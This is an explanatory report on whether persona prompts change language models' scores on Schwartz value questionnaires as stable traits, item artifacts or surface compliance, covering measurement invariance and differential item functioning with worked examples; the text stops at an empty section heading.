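# Are Value Shifts from Persona Prompts Stable Traits or Item Artifacts?

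## Persona prompts, value questionnaires and three explanations of a shift

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. A persona prompt tells the model to answer or act as a given person or character, such as an eighty-year-old, a left-wing voter or a retired police officer. Researchers often follow the persona prompt with a psychological questionnaire, and the model's answers change with the persona. Some of these questionnaires measure values, the broad goals that people treat as important in their lives. A value shift is the difference between a model's value scores with and without a persona prompt, or between its scores under two personas.

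A one-sentence persona prompt can shift a model's scores on a value questionnaire, but it is harder to find out what has changed. Suppose a model scores high on security when it answers as a police officer. It may also give more cautious advice and choose safer plans in tasks that never mention security. Or it may give the answers expected of a police officer on the questionnaire and behave as before elsewhere. The whole difference may also come from the wording of two or three questions.

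### What a persona prompt looks like

Persona prompts range from a single fact to a short biography. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used one-line descriptions such as "You are 80 years old or older. Please think, behave, and talk accordingly." They put the description in the system prompt, which precedes the conversation and gives instructions for all of it, and sent the questionnaire as an ordinary message. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) describes the same split between system prompt and message, using personas whose social and psychological attributes vary at random.

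Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of persona prompt in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*. Some prompts gave an age, a gender, an occupation and a hobby. Others gave only a title and a surname, or a sketch of two or three sentences that the model had written earlier. A more direct prompt, the "value anchor", tells the model to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws".

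These prompts differ in how directly they indicate the values being measured. An age mentions no values, so a model that scores higher on tradition as an eighty-year-old must be drawing on an association between age and tradition learned in training. A value anchor comes close to naming the value that the questionnaire measures, so a high score on that value shows little more than that the model can follow an instruction. Scores on the values that the prompt leaves out are more interesting.

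### Schwartz's ten values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Both research groups rely on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Someone who values obedience, for example, does so at work, at school and in sport, whereas an opinion about one law is only an attitude. By this definition, a persona's "security" would hardly count as a value if it appeared only on a questionnaire.

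He distinguishes ten basic values, which he groups under four broader headings.

| Value | What the person is after | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
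| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of whatever might upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

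The values form a circle, so universalism in the bottom row sits next to self-direction in the top one. Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that anything that correlates with one value should correlate less and less with the others the further they are from it around the circle. The human data mostly fit this pattern. In a South African sample of 3,210 people, an index of appetite for change correlated at +.37 with stimulation, +.26 with hedonism and −.31 with security.

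This gives a useful check on persona prompts, because a rise in security should also raise conformity and tradition and lower stimulation and self-direction. Rozen and colleagues found this kind of pattern in most of the six models they tested, which included GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours came close behind, and the opposing values scored lowest. The prompt had mentioned only the anchor, so the models did more than echo the instruction. But they also saw all 57 plainly worded items in one session, and a model that has learned what rule-abiding people are like could produce the whole pattern from that knowledge without behaving differently elsewhere.

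The usual instrument is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item (a single question or statement) briefly describes a person, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The versions most common in research on models have 21, 40 or 57 items. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer et al., 2025) presents a newer, related scale with 20 items, which the European Social Survey has used since its 2025–26 round. One of its two security items reads "It is important to this person to be personally safe and secure." One can guess how a model would answer that item if its persona prompt described a retired police officer.

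A value score is the average of the answers to that value's items, with a correction. Some respondents rate nearly everything as "like me", so researchers usually subtract the respondent's average over all the items, a step called centring. Borg and Bardi note that the subtracted average is usually read as a mere response style, such as acquiescence, the habit of agreeing whatever an item says. With $\bar{x}_v$ for the average on value $v$ and $\bar{x}$ for the average over everything, the shift is

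$$\text{shift}_v = (\bar{x}_v - \bar{x})_{\text{persona}} - (\bar{x}_v - \bar{x})_{\text{no persona}}$$

Suppose the officer persona answers two security items with 6 and 5, and averages 4.2 over the questionnaire. Its centred security score is 5.5 − 4.2 = 1.3. Without the persona, the model answers 4 and 4 and averages 4.5, which gives −0.5. The centred score shifts by 1.8 points, although the raw security average rises by only 1.5. Centring also means that a rise in one value lowers the centred scores of the others, even if the model's answers to their items stay the same. Anyone who sees stimulation fall under a safety-minded persona should therefore check the raw answers before attributing the fall to Schwartz's circle.

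Many studies of models measure personality instead of values, usually with the Big Five traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). These traits are broad tendencies in how people think, feel and behave, whereas values are what people consider important, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

### Latent variables and reliability

Nobody can directly observe how much a person values security. Researchers infer it from how answers to several items vary together, treating it as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity assumed to influence all the answers. Each answer also reflects noise and peculiarities of the item, such as an odd word or a second clause that the respondent dislikes. Averaging over enough items reduces the effect of these peculiarities, but the 21-item PVQ has only two items for security. A two-point jump on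 one of them raises the security score by a full point even if the other does not change.

Reliability is the consistency of a score. One common measure, alpha, shows how closely the items for the same construct (the thing a set of items is meant to measure) rise and fall together, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Schwartz reports average alphas for the ten values of .57 with the 21-item version, .64 with 40 items and .77 with 57. These figures are modest partly because he chose items to cover different sides of each value. Researchers can also check reliability by repeating the test. Security scores correlated at .88 over two weeks among Israeli students and at .70 over six weeks among German students.

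A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Schwartz suggested that people might profess values they don't act on, and he looked for evidence outside the questionnaire. For example, Israeli economics students scored 3.54 on power against 2.66 for humanities students, which fits the careers they had chosen. All of this evidence concerns humans, so researchers who give the PVQ to a language model have to gather their own.

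### Three ways to explain the same shift

If a persona prompt raises a model's security score, one explanation is a trait-like change in the model. Under this explanation, the prompt has moved the latent variable, and the questionnaire measures a tendency that also appears in other items, situations and tasks.

The score may instead reflect an item artifact, a difference caused by the wording, direction, order or format of particular items. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Big Five questionnaire scores drifted markedly when the researchers rewrote the question text. If rewording alone can shift scores, so can a persona prompt that happens to interact with certain words in the items.

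Surface compliance, which is harder to catch, occurs when the model gives the answer that the persona description implies wherever the question makes that answer recognisable, with no matching change elsewhere. Song and colleagues argue that standard items invite this because their wording reveals what they measure. Because compliance moves all the recognisable security items in the same direction, it may pass statistical checks that would expose a faulty item.

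A concrete persona helps distinguish the three explanations. The example prompt is "You are a retired police officer, and safety matters a great deal to you," and four probes follow it.

- A plain item describes someone for whom living in a safe place is important.
- A reverse-keyed item, for which agreement counts against the construct, describes someone who does not care whether the neighbourhood is dangerous. It has to be written specially, because PVQ portraits all describe people who hold the value in question; *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, which presents short scales of the same type, states that they involve no reverse scoring.
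- A disguised item describes conduct and leaves the value unnamed. Song and colleagues rewrote a PVQ security item as a portrait of someone who double-checks the locks at night and likes streets where little happens.
- In a practical dilemma, a nephew asks whether to take a steady job at the town hall or spend a year crewing on a sailing boat.

For the artifact column, the table assumes that the persona makes the model agree more with everything.

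| Probe | Trait-like change | Item artifact | Surface compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain item | More agreement | More agreement | More agreement |
| Reverse-keyed item | Less agreement | More agreement | Less agreement |
| Disguised item | More agreement | More agreement | Little change, unless the model sees through the disguise |
| Dilemma | Advice favours the steady job more often | No change | Little or no change |

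Most value questionnaires consist of plain items, which cannot distinguish between the three explanations. The reverse-keyed item exposes the drift towards agreement but cannot separate a trait from compliance, because a model that recognises the topic can reject the careless neighbour as easily as it endorses the careful one. The items in the bottom two rows are needed to separate a trait from compliance.

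Other artifacts produce different patterns. If the persona prompt changes answers only when an item contains the word "safe", the answer to the plain item shifts and the answer to the disguised one does not, just as with compliance. Testing several plain items with different wording would distinguish the two explanations, since compliance should shift the answers to all of them.

A single dilemma also proves little. The model might recommend the town hall job for its pension even without a persona, which would leave no room for a shift. Human values are weak predictors of single acts too, as in the South African sample, where security correlated at only −.06 with alcohol use. A fair test needs many dilemmas in which the model without a persona does not already favour the safe option.

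Compliance can also be broad enough to count as a trait. If a model works out what a safety-minded officer would say about the locks, the nephew, a holiday plan and a letter to the council, and says it every time, its tendency shows across items, situations and tasks. For practical purposes that is a trait, however the model arrives at it. The compliance and trait explanations therefore differ in how widely they expect the shift to appear.

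### What "stable" and "trait" mean here

Nobody expects the officer persona to last after the prompt is removed. A persona prompt changes only the text from which the model predicts and leaves the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, as they were. "Stable" therefore means that, while the prompt is in force, the shift persists across rewordings, repeated runs, new tasks and later stages of a conversation. This standard is looser than the one for people, whose traits are supposed to last for years.

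The baseline can also be unreliable. When Rozen and colleagues gave their models the questionnaire with no persona, the answers either hardly varied from run to run or contradicted each other on items for the same value. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but any shift is a difference between two measurements, so noise in either one affects it.

This report uses "trait" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses, so saying that a persona has a security trait predicts what the model will write. This requires no view about consciousness. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "construct" in the same way and makes no claim about experience or sentience.

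### Who needs the answer

Survey researchers have the most immediate stake. Many now build "silicon samples" by having a model fill in a questionnaire once for each of many personas. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists opinion estimation, market research and piloting questionnaires among the uses. Esomar, a trade body for market research, issued guidance for buyers of synthetic data in 2025. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to answer some questions almost unanimously. That is roughly what one would expect if models answer from the label in the prompt, though other mechanisms could produce it.

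*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that a synthetic population can match the human answers to every question and still consist of respondents whose combinations of answers occur in no real person. Checking the totals for each question will not reveal this problem. A researcher who wants only the share of people answering "yes" may be able to accept this, but predicting how security-minded people would react to a new policy requires personas whose concern for security carries over to questions that nobody has asked yet. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) adds that assigning a persona can amplify stereotypes.

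Companies that deploy characters, such as a patient tutor or a gruff sergeant in a game, need the persona to shape how the model behaves in conversation, not just how it answers a questionnaire. A high score on patience doesn't help a pupil if the tutor snaps at the third wrong answer. Persona effects may not extend far beyond questionnaires. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* expects strong effects on questionnaires but cites earlier reports of only limited ones when models label texts.

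The stakes are higher when someone uses a questionnaire to judge how a model will treat people who depend on it, as in the examples Song and colleagues give of emotional support, ethical advice and chatbots for children. They found that demographic personas shifted questionnaire scores broadly in line with differences between human groups, but the models' replies to everyday requests showed no such pattern. If that holds generally, a developer could approve a cautious persona based on its security score and then release a chatbot that is no more careful than it was without the persona.

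## Measurement invariance across persona conditions

Psychologists faced the problem of item artifacts long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model. If Spaniards score higher than Danes on security, they may care more about security, or they may read one of the items differently, and the average score combines both effects. Measurement invariance means that items relate to the latent variable in the same way in every group. If it holds, different readings of the items cannot explain the gap.

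*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues) applies the requirement of measurement invariance to experimental conditions as well as to groups of people. A persona prompt is such a condition, so the researcher collects answers with and without the officer prompt and tests whether the items work the same way in both sets.

### The factor model

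The standard model treats each answer as a straight-line function of the latent variable: answer = intercept + loading × latent value + error. For item $i$ under condition $c$,

$$x_{ic} = \tau_{ic} + \lambda_{ic}\,\xi + \varepsilon_{ic}$$

Here $\xi$ is how much the respondent values security. The loading $\lambda$ is how many scale points the answer rises when $\xi$ rises by one unit, and the intercept $\tau$ is the answer expected when $\xi$ is zero. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, including chance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *Position*, which argues against giving AI systems tests built for humans. They define the loading as the covariance between the item and the latent variable, divided by the variance of the latent variable. The loading is therefore undefined if the latent variable doesn't vary, which is a problem with language models.

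A latent variable has no natural zero, so researchers usually set its average to zero in one group and measure the other group from there. Take the condition without a persona as the reference, and let $\kappa$ be the average latent value under the persona. The average shift on an item is then

$$\text{shift}_i = (\tau_{i,\text{persona}} - \tau_{i,\text{none}}) + \lambda_{i,\text{persona}}\,\kappa$$

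The difference in brackets is an item artifact. The last term is the part of the shift due to a change in the value itself. A value score includes both, and centring does not remove the artifact.

Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition of invariance, which the psychometrician Meredith published in 1993. With $F$ for the distribution of answers and $g$ for the group,

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

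Measurement invariance means that once we know a respondent's latent value, their group adds no information about their answers. With personas, two simulated respondents who value security equally should be equally likely to endorse an item about locked doors, even if only one of them has the officer prompt.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers rarely test this definition in one go. They start with a loose model and add one set of equalities at a time.

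| Level | What the model holds equal | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The above, plus loadings | How a value relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The above, plus intercepts | Average latent values |
| Strict | The above, plus error variances | The spread and reliability of raw scores as well |

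A value shift is a difference between averages, so measuring one requires scalar invariance. Metric invariance would be enough to test, for example, whether simulated respondents who value security more also favour stricter policing, both with and without the officer prompt.

The officer prompt could break invariance at any level. If the model treated safety at home and the safety of the state as one topic without the persona but as two unrelated topics with it, configural invariance would fail. If the item about the state still measured the same value as the others but correlated with them more weakly under the persona, its loading would drop and metric invariance would fail. In the simplest case, scalar invariance fails when an item's score shifts more than the change in the latent value can explain, perhaps because the item repeats a word from the prompt.

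Strict invariance seems especially unlikely because a detailed persona can make a model's answers more uniform, which reduces the error variance. This does not bias the averages, and researchers comparing averages usually test only up to scalar invariance.

### Fit criteria and the record of human value questionnaires

Each level is a special case of the one before it, so the models are nested. The chi-square statistic measures the gap between the averages and covariances in the data and those that the model implies. Adding equality constraints can only increase the statistic, so researchers test whether the increase is larger than chance would produce. In a large enough sample, however, even a trivial difference between groups is statistically significant.

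Most researchers therefore also look at two indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's misfit with that of a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses misfit per degree of freedom, and its best value is 0. The degrees of freedom are the number of averages and covariances in the data minus the number of estimated parameters. A common rule is to reject the stricter model if CFI falls by more than .01 or RMSEA rises by more than .015. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) credits the CFI criterion to Cheung and Rensvold.

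Decisions about invariance can be close. *COVID-19 Lockdown and Creativity*, a comparison of Chinese and German respondents, reports a CFI of .990 for its mood scale with free loadings and .978 with equal ones. RMSEA rose from .049 to .066. Each change exceeded its cut-off by only .002, so the researchers rejected full metric invariance.

The two indices can also give very different results, as they did in the best-known test of Schwartz's values. In *Bringing Values Back In*, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) analysed the 21-item PVQ with 39,596 respondents in 20 countries. Some neighbouring values on the circle correlated too highly to separate, so they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, and tested the resulting seven constructs.

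| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | .91 | .01 |
| Metric | .91 | .01 |
| Scalar | .82 | .02 |

At the scalar step, CFI fell by nine times the usual limit, while RMSEA rose by less than its limit, partly because RMSEA divides the misfit by the degrees of freedom. With 21 items, each country contributes 231 variances and covariances, so a 20-country model has thousands of degrees of freedom. Davidov and colleagues rejected scalar invariance and concluded that researchers should not compare average values across all 20 countries at once.

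Later studies had similar results. Across three rounds of the European Social Survey, researchers established metric invariance for most countries, but scalar invariance only over time within a country. Researchers using other versions of the PVQ have also had difficulty establishing equal intercepts across countries.

A failed invariance test on a language model should be interpreted cautiously, because the human questionnaire also fails in comparisons between countries, and few people would conclude that the respondents have no values. But national comparisons involve translation and different ways of life, whereas a persona experiment can use the same model and exactly the same items in both conditions. A failure of scalar invariance in such an experiment therefore has fewer benign explanations.

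CFI and RMSEA measure fit across the whole questionnaire, so one non-invariant item among 57 may barely change them. The cut-offs also come from work on human answers, and .01 may not be the right limit for answers with much less noise.

### A four-item example, and what to do when one item fails

Suppose four security items have loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the officer prompt raises the latent value by 0.5. The fourth item describes someone to whom "safety matters a great deal", which repeats the prompt almost word for word.

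| Item | Loading | Predicted shift | Observed shift | Observed shift ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.7 |

The raw security score rises by 0.76, the average of the observed shifts. Of that, 0.46 comes from the latent value and 0.30 from the fourth item's extra 1.2 points, so the wording of one item accounts for about 39% of the apparent value shift.

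A factor model does not remove the problem if it holds all four intercepts equal across persona conditions. It then estimates one latent rise for all the items, about 0.85 in a simple least-squares fit. This is too much for the first three items and only half of what the fourth requires, so the model fits poorly, and the poor fit is a sign of the problem.

The usual remedy is partial invariance. The researcher lets the fourth item's intercept differ between conditions and keeps the other three equal, which returns the estimate to 0.5. Davidov and colleagues did this for Denmark and Spain. They freed five of the 21 intercepts, and the fit was then acceptable (CFI = .92), so they could compare the two countries' averages. Spaniards placed more importance on security, by .91 of a scale point, and Danes placed more on hedonism, by .40.

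Davidov and colleagues require at least two equal intercepts for each construct. The 21-item PVQ has only two security items, so a researcher who frees the intercept of either one no longer meets this condition. Testing a security shift properly requires a longer version of the PVQ.

Partial invariance also assumes that certain items measure the value in the same way across conditions, which the data cannot confirm. The same four shifts would appear if the latent value had risen by 1.7 and the prompt had suppressed scores on the first three items. Researchers usually assume that the majority of items are invariant, which is reasonable here because the fourth item visibly echoes the prompt. If the four items had split evenly, the result would depend on which pair served as anchors.

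A persona prompt may also disturb every item a little instead of one item a lot. *Approximate Measurement Invariance* describes partial invariance as fixing small item differences at exactly zero and leaving large ones free. Approximate methods instead allow many small differences, typically by assuming they cluster around zero. A related method, alignment, searches for the solution in which most item differences are small and a few are large.

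Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, tried alignment on a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions, which measured trust in scientists rather than values. Metric invariance held, scalar invariance failed, and the partial-invariance model produced no solution. Alignment worked for only two of the four factors. The new ranking correlated at .971 with the original, although 62 of the 68 countries and regions changed position. Most of that movement came from dropping two factors. When Yang and Ma compared aligned and unaligned scores for the two remaining factors, the correlation was .995 and the typical change was one rank.

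A group difference can remain after correcting for biased items. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, found that Black Americans still scored higher than white Americans on a scale of child-rearing attitudes after the correction, but the gap was smaller. The correction also strengthened the scale's relationship with policy attitudes. Similarly, a persona shift could be partly real even if the scale fails scalar invariance across personas.

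### What counts as a respondent

Testing measurement invariance requires respondents who differ from one another, because loadings are estimated from how answers vary together across respondents. A language model looks more like a single respondent, both without a persona and with the officer prompt. Sühr and colleagues list as an open problem whether a model should count as an individual, a population or something else. Researchers who want to run the test still have to choose what to treat as respondents, and they have used or could use repeated samples, paraphrases, biographies or different models.

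Repeated sampling is the easiest option. The researcher sends the same prompt 500 times with different seeds, the numbers that start the random choice of words, and treats each run as a person. If sampling is not random, all 500 rows are identical and there is nothing to analyse. With some randomness, the data resemble one person's answers to the same questionnaire on 500 occasions. They show how consistent that person is, but almost nothing about how security items correlate among people who value security to different degrees.

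Correlations in such data can mislead in either direction. If each item is asked in a separate session, the random choice on one item is independent of the choice on the next, so the true correlation between items is zero and no factor will appear, even if the persona strongly affects every answer. If all the items share a session, the model predicts later answers from text that includes its earlier ones, so any correlation may show only that the later answers follow the earlier ones.

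When a model's answers are nearly deterministic, a few errors can produce a spurious factor. Suppose a model answers 5 to every security item in 490 of 500 runs, but reads the scale backwards in the other ten and answers 2. The items would correlate perfectly and form a factor, entirely because of those ten mistakes. Extra runs don't help, because they make the chi-square test more sensitive without adding new respondents. Ten thousand samples from two prompts are still data on only two prompts, but they can make a tiny difference highly significant.

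*Answering the persona, not the person* measures how little variation repeated runs add. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini with the real participants' answers. Human answers still vary a good deal after accounting for the attributes in the persona. Rerunning the same persona produced only 12% as much variation.

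Paraphrases produce more variation. Rewording the persona prompt may create something like a new respondent, but rewording the questionnaire changes the items, and so may change the intercepts and loadings that the test is supposed to compare. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without personas on the Political Compass, a test of political opinions. A paraphrased English version moved the economic scores of four models by between 0.9 and 2.5 points. A researcher who treated answers to such versions as if they came from different people would mistake differences between questions for differences between respondents.

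Biographies come closest to meeting the factor model's requirements, because they describe people who should differ in their values. They can be very detailed. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the language model is given one real person's answers to every item of one questionnaire, then fills in a different questionnaire as that person. The study draws 40 people for each pair of questionnaires from a panel of 2,058. That suits its purpose, but an invariance test would need many more people.

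Even then, simulated people differ from one another more predictably than real people do. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, the persona explained 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in answers to attitude questions as the same attributes explained among humans. The human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the models' along about five. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that studies of simulated samples consistently find too little variance.

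Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and three questionnaires about work, none of which measures values. The models' answers were so coherent that reliability statistics such as alpha could look better than the human data would justify. High loadings in both persona conditions may therefore mean only that the model draws on the same few cues for every item, and such loadings could easily pass a test of metric invariance.

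Using different models as respondents avoids dependence on a single system, but the sample is hard to define. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a handful of originals. The models are more like members of a few large families than independent people. A result across models would also describe how models in general respond to the officer prompt, which may not hold for the model a company plans to use.

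A sensible design would use a few hundred biographies and give each to the model twice, once with the sentence "safety matters a great deal to you" and once without. The biographies give the reference condition real variation, which a bare model lacks. The analysis must account for the pairing of answers. A strong sentence could still overwhelm the biographies and push nearly all answers to the top of the scale, leaving too little variation to estimate the loadings.

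### The dispute over whether invariance is necessary

Crowding at the end of a scale is also central to the case against requiring invariance. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that much of the non-invariance in international surveys arises because scales have fixed end points. When group averages lie far apart, the items cannot all move by the amounts the factor model predicts.

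Suppose three security items have loadings of 1 and average 3.0, 4.0 and 5.5 on a six-point scale. If the latent value rises by 1.5, the first two averages can rise to 4.5 and 5.5. The third would have to reach 7, but the scale stops at 6, so it rises by at most 0.5. A scalar test would flag that item even if all respondents understood it in the same way. Strong persona prompts are likely to cause this often. Models with thresholds, the points on the latent scale where respondents move from one answer category to the next, better handle separate answer categories and the ends of the scale. Zheng uses one for this reason. But no model can recover differences among respondents who all chose the top answer.

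Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed invariance test does not show that people in different countries understand the items differently. They prefer to check whether scores relate to other variables as theory predicts, and they found that non-invariance did little harm to those relationships.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reject several of these arguments as conceptually and statistically wrong. Welzel and colleagues treat a value as the combination of its questionnaire items, so the items need not share a common cause. Meuleman and colleagues object that this view lacks a theoretical justification and makes a questionnaire harder to validate. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accept some of the criticism of relying narrowly on one statistical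 tool but maintain that a score can relate to other variables as expected and still be biased. Welzel and colleagues answer both groups in *Against the Mainstream* by defending their mathematical proof that unequal averages on closed scales produce non-invariance.

The proof shows that a failed test can have a harmless cause, but a researcher with one failed test still doesn't know whether its cause was harmless.

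Item bias can also distort relationships with other variables, so they are not a neutral check. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, simulated countries whose item intercepts differed and correlated their scores with an outside measure. The bias generally weakened the correlations and made them unstable. Bias in the same direction as the construct inflated them, and bias in the opposite direction suppressed them. Inflation is especially likely with persona prompts. The word "safety" in the officer prompt may raise the questionnaire score and also change the answers in a test scenario that uses the same word. The two would then agree even if the prompt had not produced a broader concern for security.

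Another argument against the requirement is that, if every group answers the same fixed questionnaire, researchers can define the construct as whatever those items measure together. An item that behaves differently in one group may then be part of the real difference, and removing it would change the concept. There is also no statistical reason to prefer partial invariance to a plain average of all the items, because each method makes its own assumption about where the item differences lie. In the four-item example, 0.76 would be a legitimate measure of how far the persona moves the score on this questionnaire.

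That defence is fair for a pollster who will only ever use those four items, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know whether the persona has a trait. New security items that did not repeat the prompt would shift by about 0.46, not the forecast 0.76.

Sterner and Goretzko suggest treating non-invariance as information and building explicit models of its causes. Researchers who compare countries can seldom test such a causal model by experiment, because they cannot change where people grew up. Researchers who study a language model can remove the word "safety" from the prompt, ask the four questions again, and see whether the fourth item still moves by 1.7.

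## Differential item functioning and the choice of anchor items

Removing a word from the prompt is a good experiment once someone knows which item to watch, but CFI and RMSEA cannot identify that item. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis tests invariance one item at a time. Here, it tests whether the officer prompt still changes the answer to an item among simulated people who value security equally.

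The word "equally" means that an item can shift a long way without any DIF if the persona has raised the value itself. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the methods, calls such a difference in the latent variable "impact". It also stresses that DIF does not make an item unfair or faulty. DIF is a reason for the researcher to read the item again.

The respondents below are the simulated people with biographies from the design described earlier. They answer the security items with and without the safety sentence.

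### Matching on the rest score

Researchers cannot observe how much a respondent values security, so they match respondents on a proxy, usually the rest score. This is the respondent's total on the security items other than the one under study, which would otherwise count towards its own benchmark. The researchers then compare the two conditions only within each level of the rest score.

The rest score contains error, which matters more when the persona prompt is strong. A rest score of 20, for example, may be ordinary with the persona but unusually high without it, so some respondents without it may have reached 20 by luck. The persona respondents at 20 then value security more, on average, than the others at 20, and an item without DIF seems to favour them. Wallin and Huang note that this problem disappears under the Rasch model, in which every item has the same loading, if the researcher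 matches on the total score and no item has DIF. Otherwise it needs a correction. SIBTEST, a test described in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026), makes one by adjusting the item averages before comparing them.

Rest scores also work poorly for short scales. The 21-item PVQ has only two security items, so the rest score for one is just the answer to the other. And if the prompt pushes nearly everyone to the top of the scale, few respondents in one condition will have the same rest score as respondents in the other.

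### The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio

The Mantel-Haenszel method compares odds, meaning the share of respondents who endorse an item divided by the share who don't. It requires yes-or-no data, so the researcher must reduce the six PVQ answer options to two, for example by counting "like me" and "very much like me" as endorsement. The researcher can still match respondents using their full six-step answers.

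Here are invented results for one item, with 100 answers per condition in each band of rest scores. The last two columns show two ways the persona might affect the item.

| Rest score | Endorse without persona | Endorse with persona, case A | Endorse with persona, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 53% | 75% |
| Middle | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| High | 60% | 87% | 75% |

In the middle band the odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 without the persona and 0.75/0.25 = 3 with it. The odds ratio is 3/0.67 = 4.5. To combine the bands, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers in band $k$ who endorse and don't endorse with the persona, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers without it, and $N_k$ the total:

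$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no DIF. Cases A and B both give 4.5. In case A, the persona multiplies the odds by 4.5 in every band. In case B, the ratio falls from 12 in the low band to 2 in the high band, but the formula averages across bands, so its result doesn't show this change.

### Regression and item response curves

Logistic regression can separate the two cases. With $S$ for the rest score and $G$ equal to 1 with the persona and 0 without it,

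$$\ln(\text{odds of endorsing}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 S G$$

If $\beta_2$ differs from zero and $\beta_3$ does not, the item has uniform DIF, meaning that the persona adds the same amount to the log odds at every rest score. Case A has uniform DIF, with $\beta_2 = \ln 4.5 = 1.5$. If $\beta_3$ differs from zero, the item has non-uniform DIF, meaning that the persona's effect depends on the rest score. In case B, $\beta_3$ cancels $\beta_1$ exactly, so when the prompt contains the safety sentence, the answer no longer depends on how much the simulated person values security, and the item's loading in the factor model is zero.

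Ordinal logistic regression keeps all six answer categories. It models the odds of answering in category $r$ or higher, for every $r$ at once, with a separate constant for each step of the scale and the same three slopes. Wallin and Huang describe an extension in which the group effect can differ from step to step. That would suit a persona that makes "very much like me" more common but does not affect the lower answers.

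Item response theory replaces the rest score with an estimate of the latent variable. The researcher compares the conditions by drawing a curve for each, showing how the probability of endorsing the item rises with the value. Without DIF, the curves coincide. The area between them measures DIF, but the researcher has to choose between a signed area, in which differences can cancel out if the curves cross, and an absolute one. DIF can also cancel out across items. If the persona raises endorsement of one security item and lowers endorsement of another, the security score may look unchanged, while small effects in the same direction add up.

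A single model fitted without a term for the condition can absorb the persona's effect, so checking whether the persona answers lie above its predictions is not a reliable test. *CurveShift* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, shows this by simulation. The simulated data contained a true effect of 0.5 logits (units of log odds) on hard tasks for newer agents, but this method recovered only 0.016, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. The model had absorbed nearly the whole effect by estimating the newer agents to be more able and the hard tasks to be easier and more discriminating. The remedy was to estimate ability from the easy and medium tasks only and to fix the discrimination values.

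### Effect size and significance

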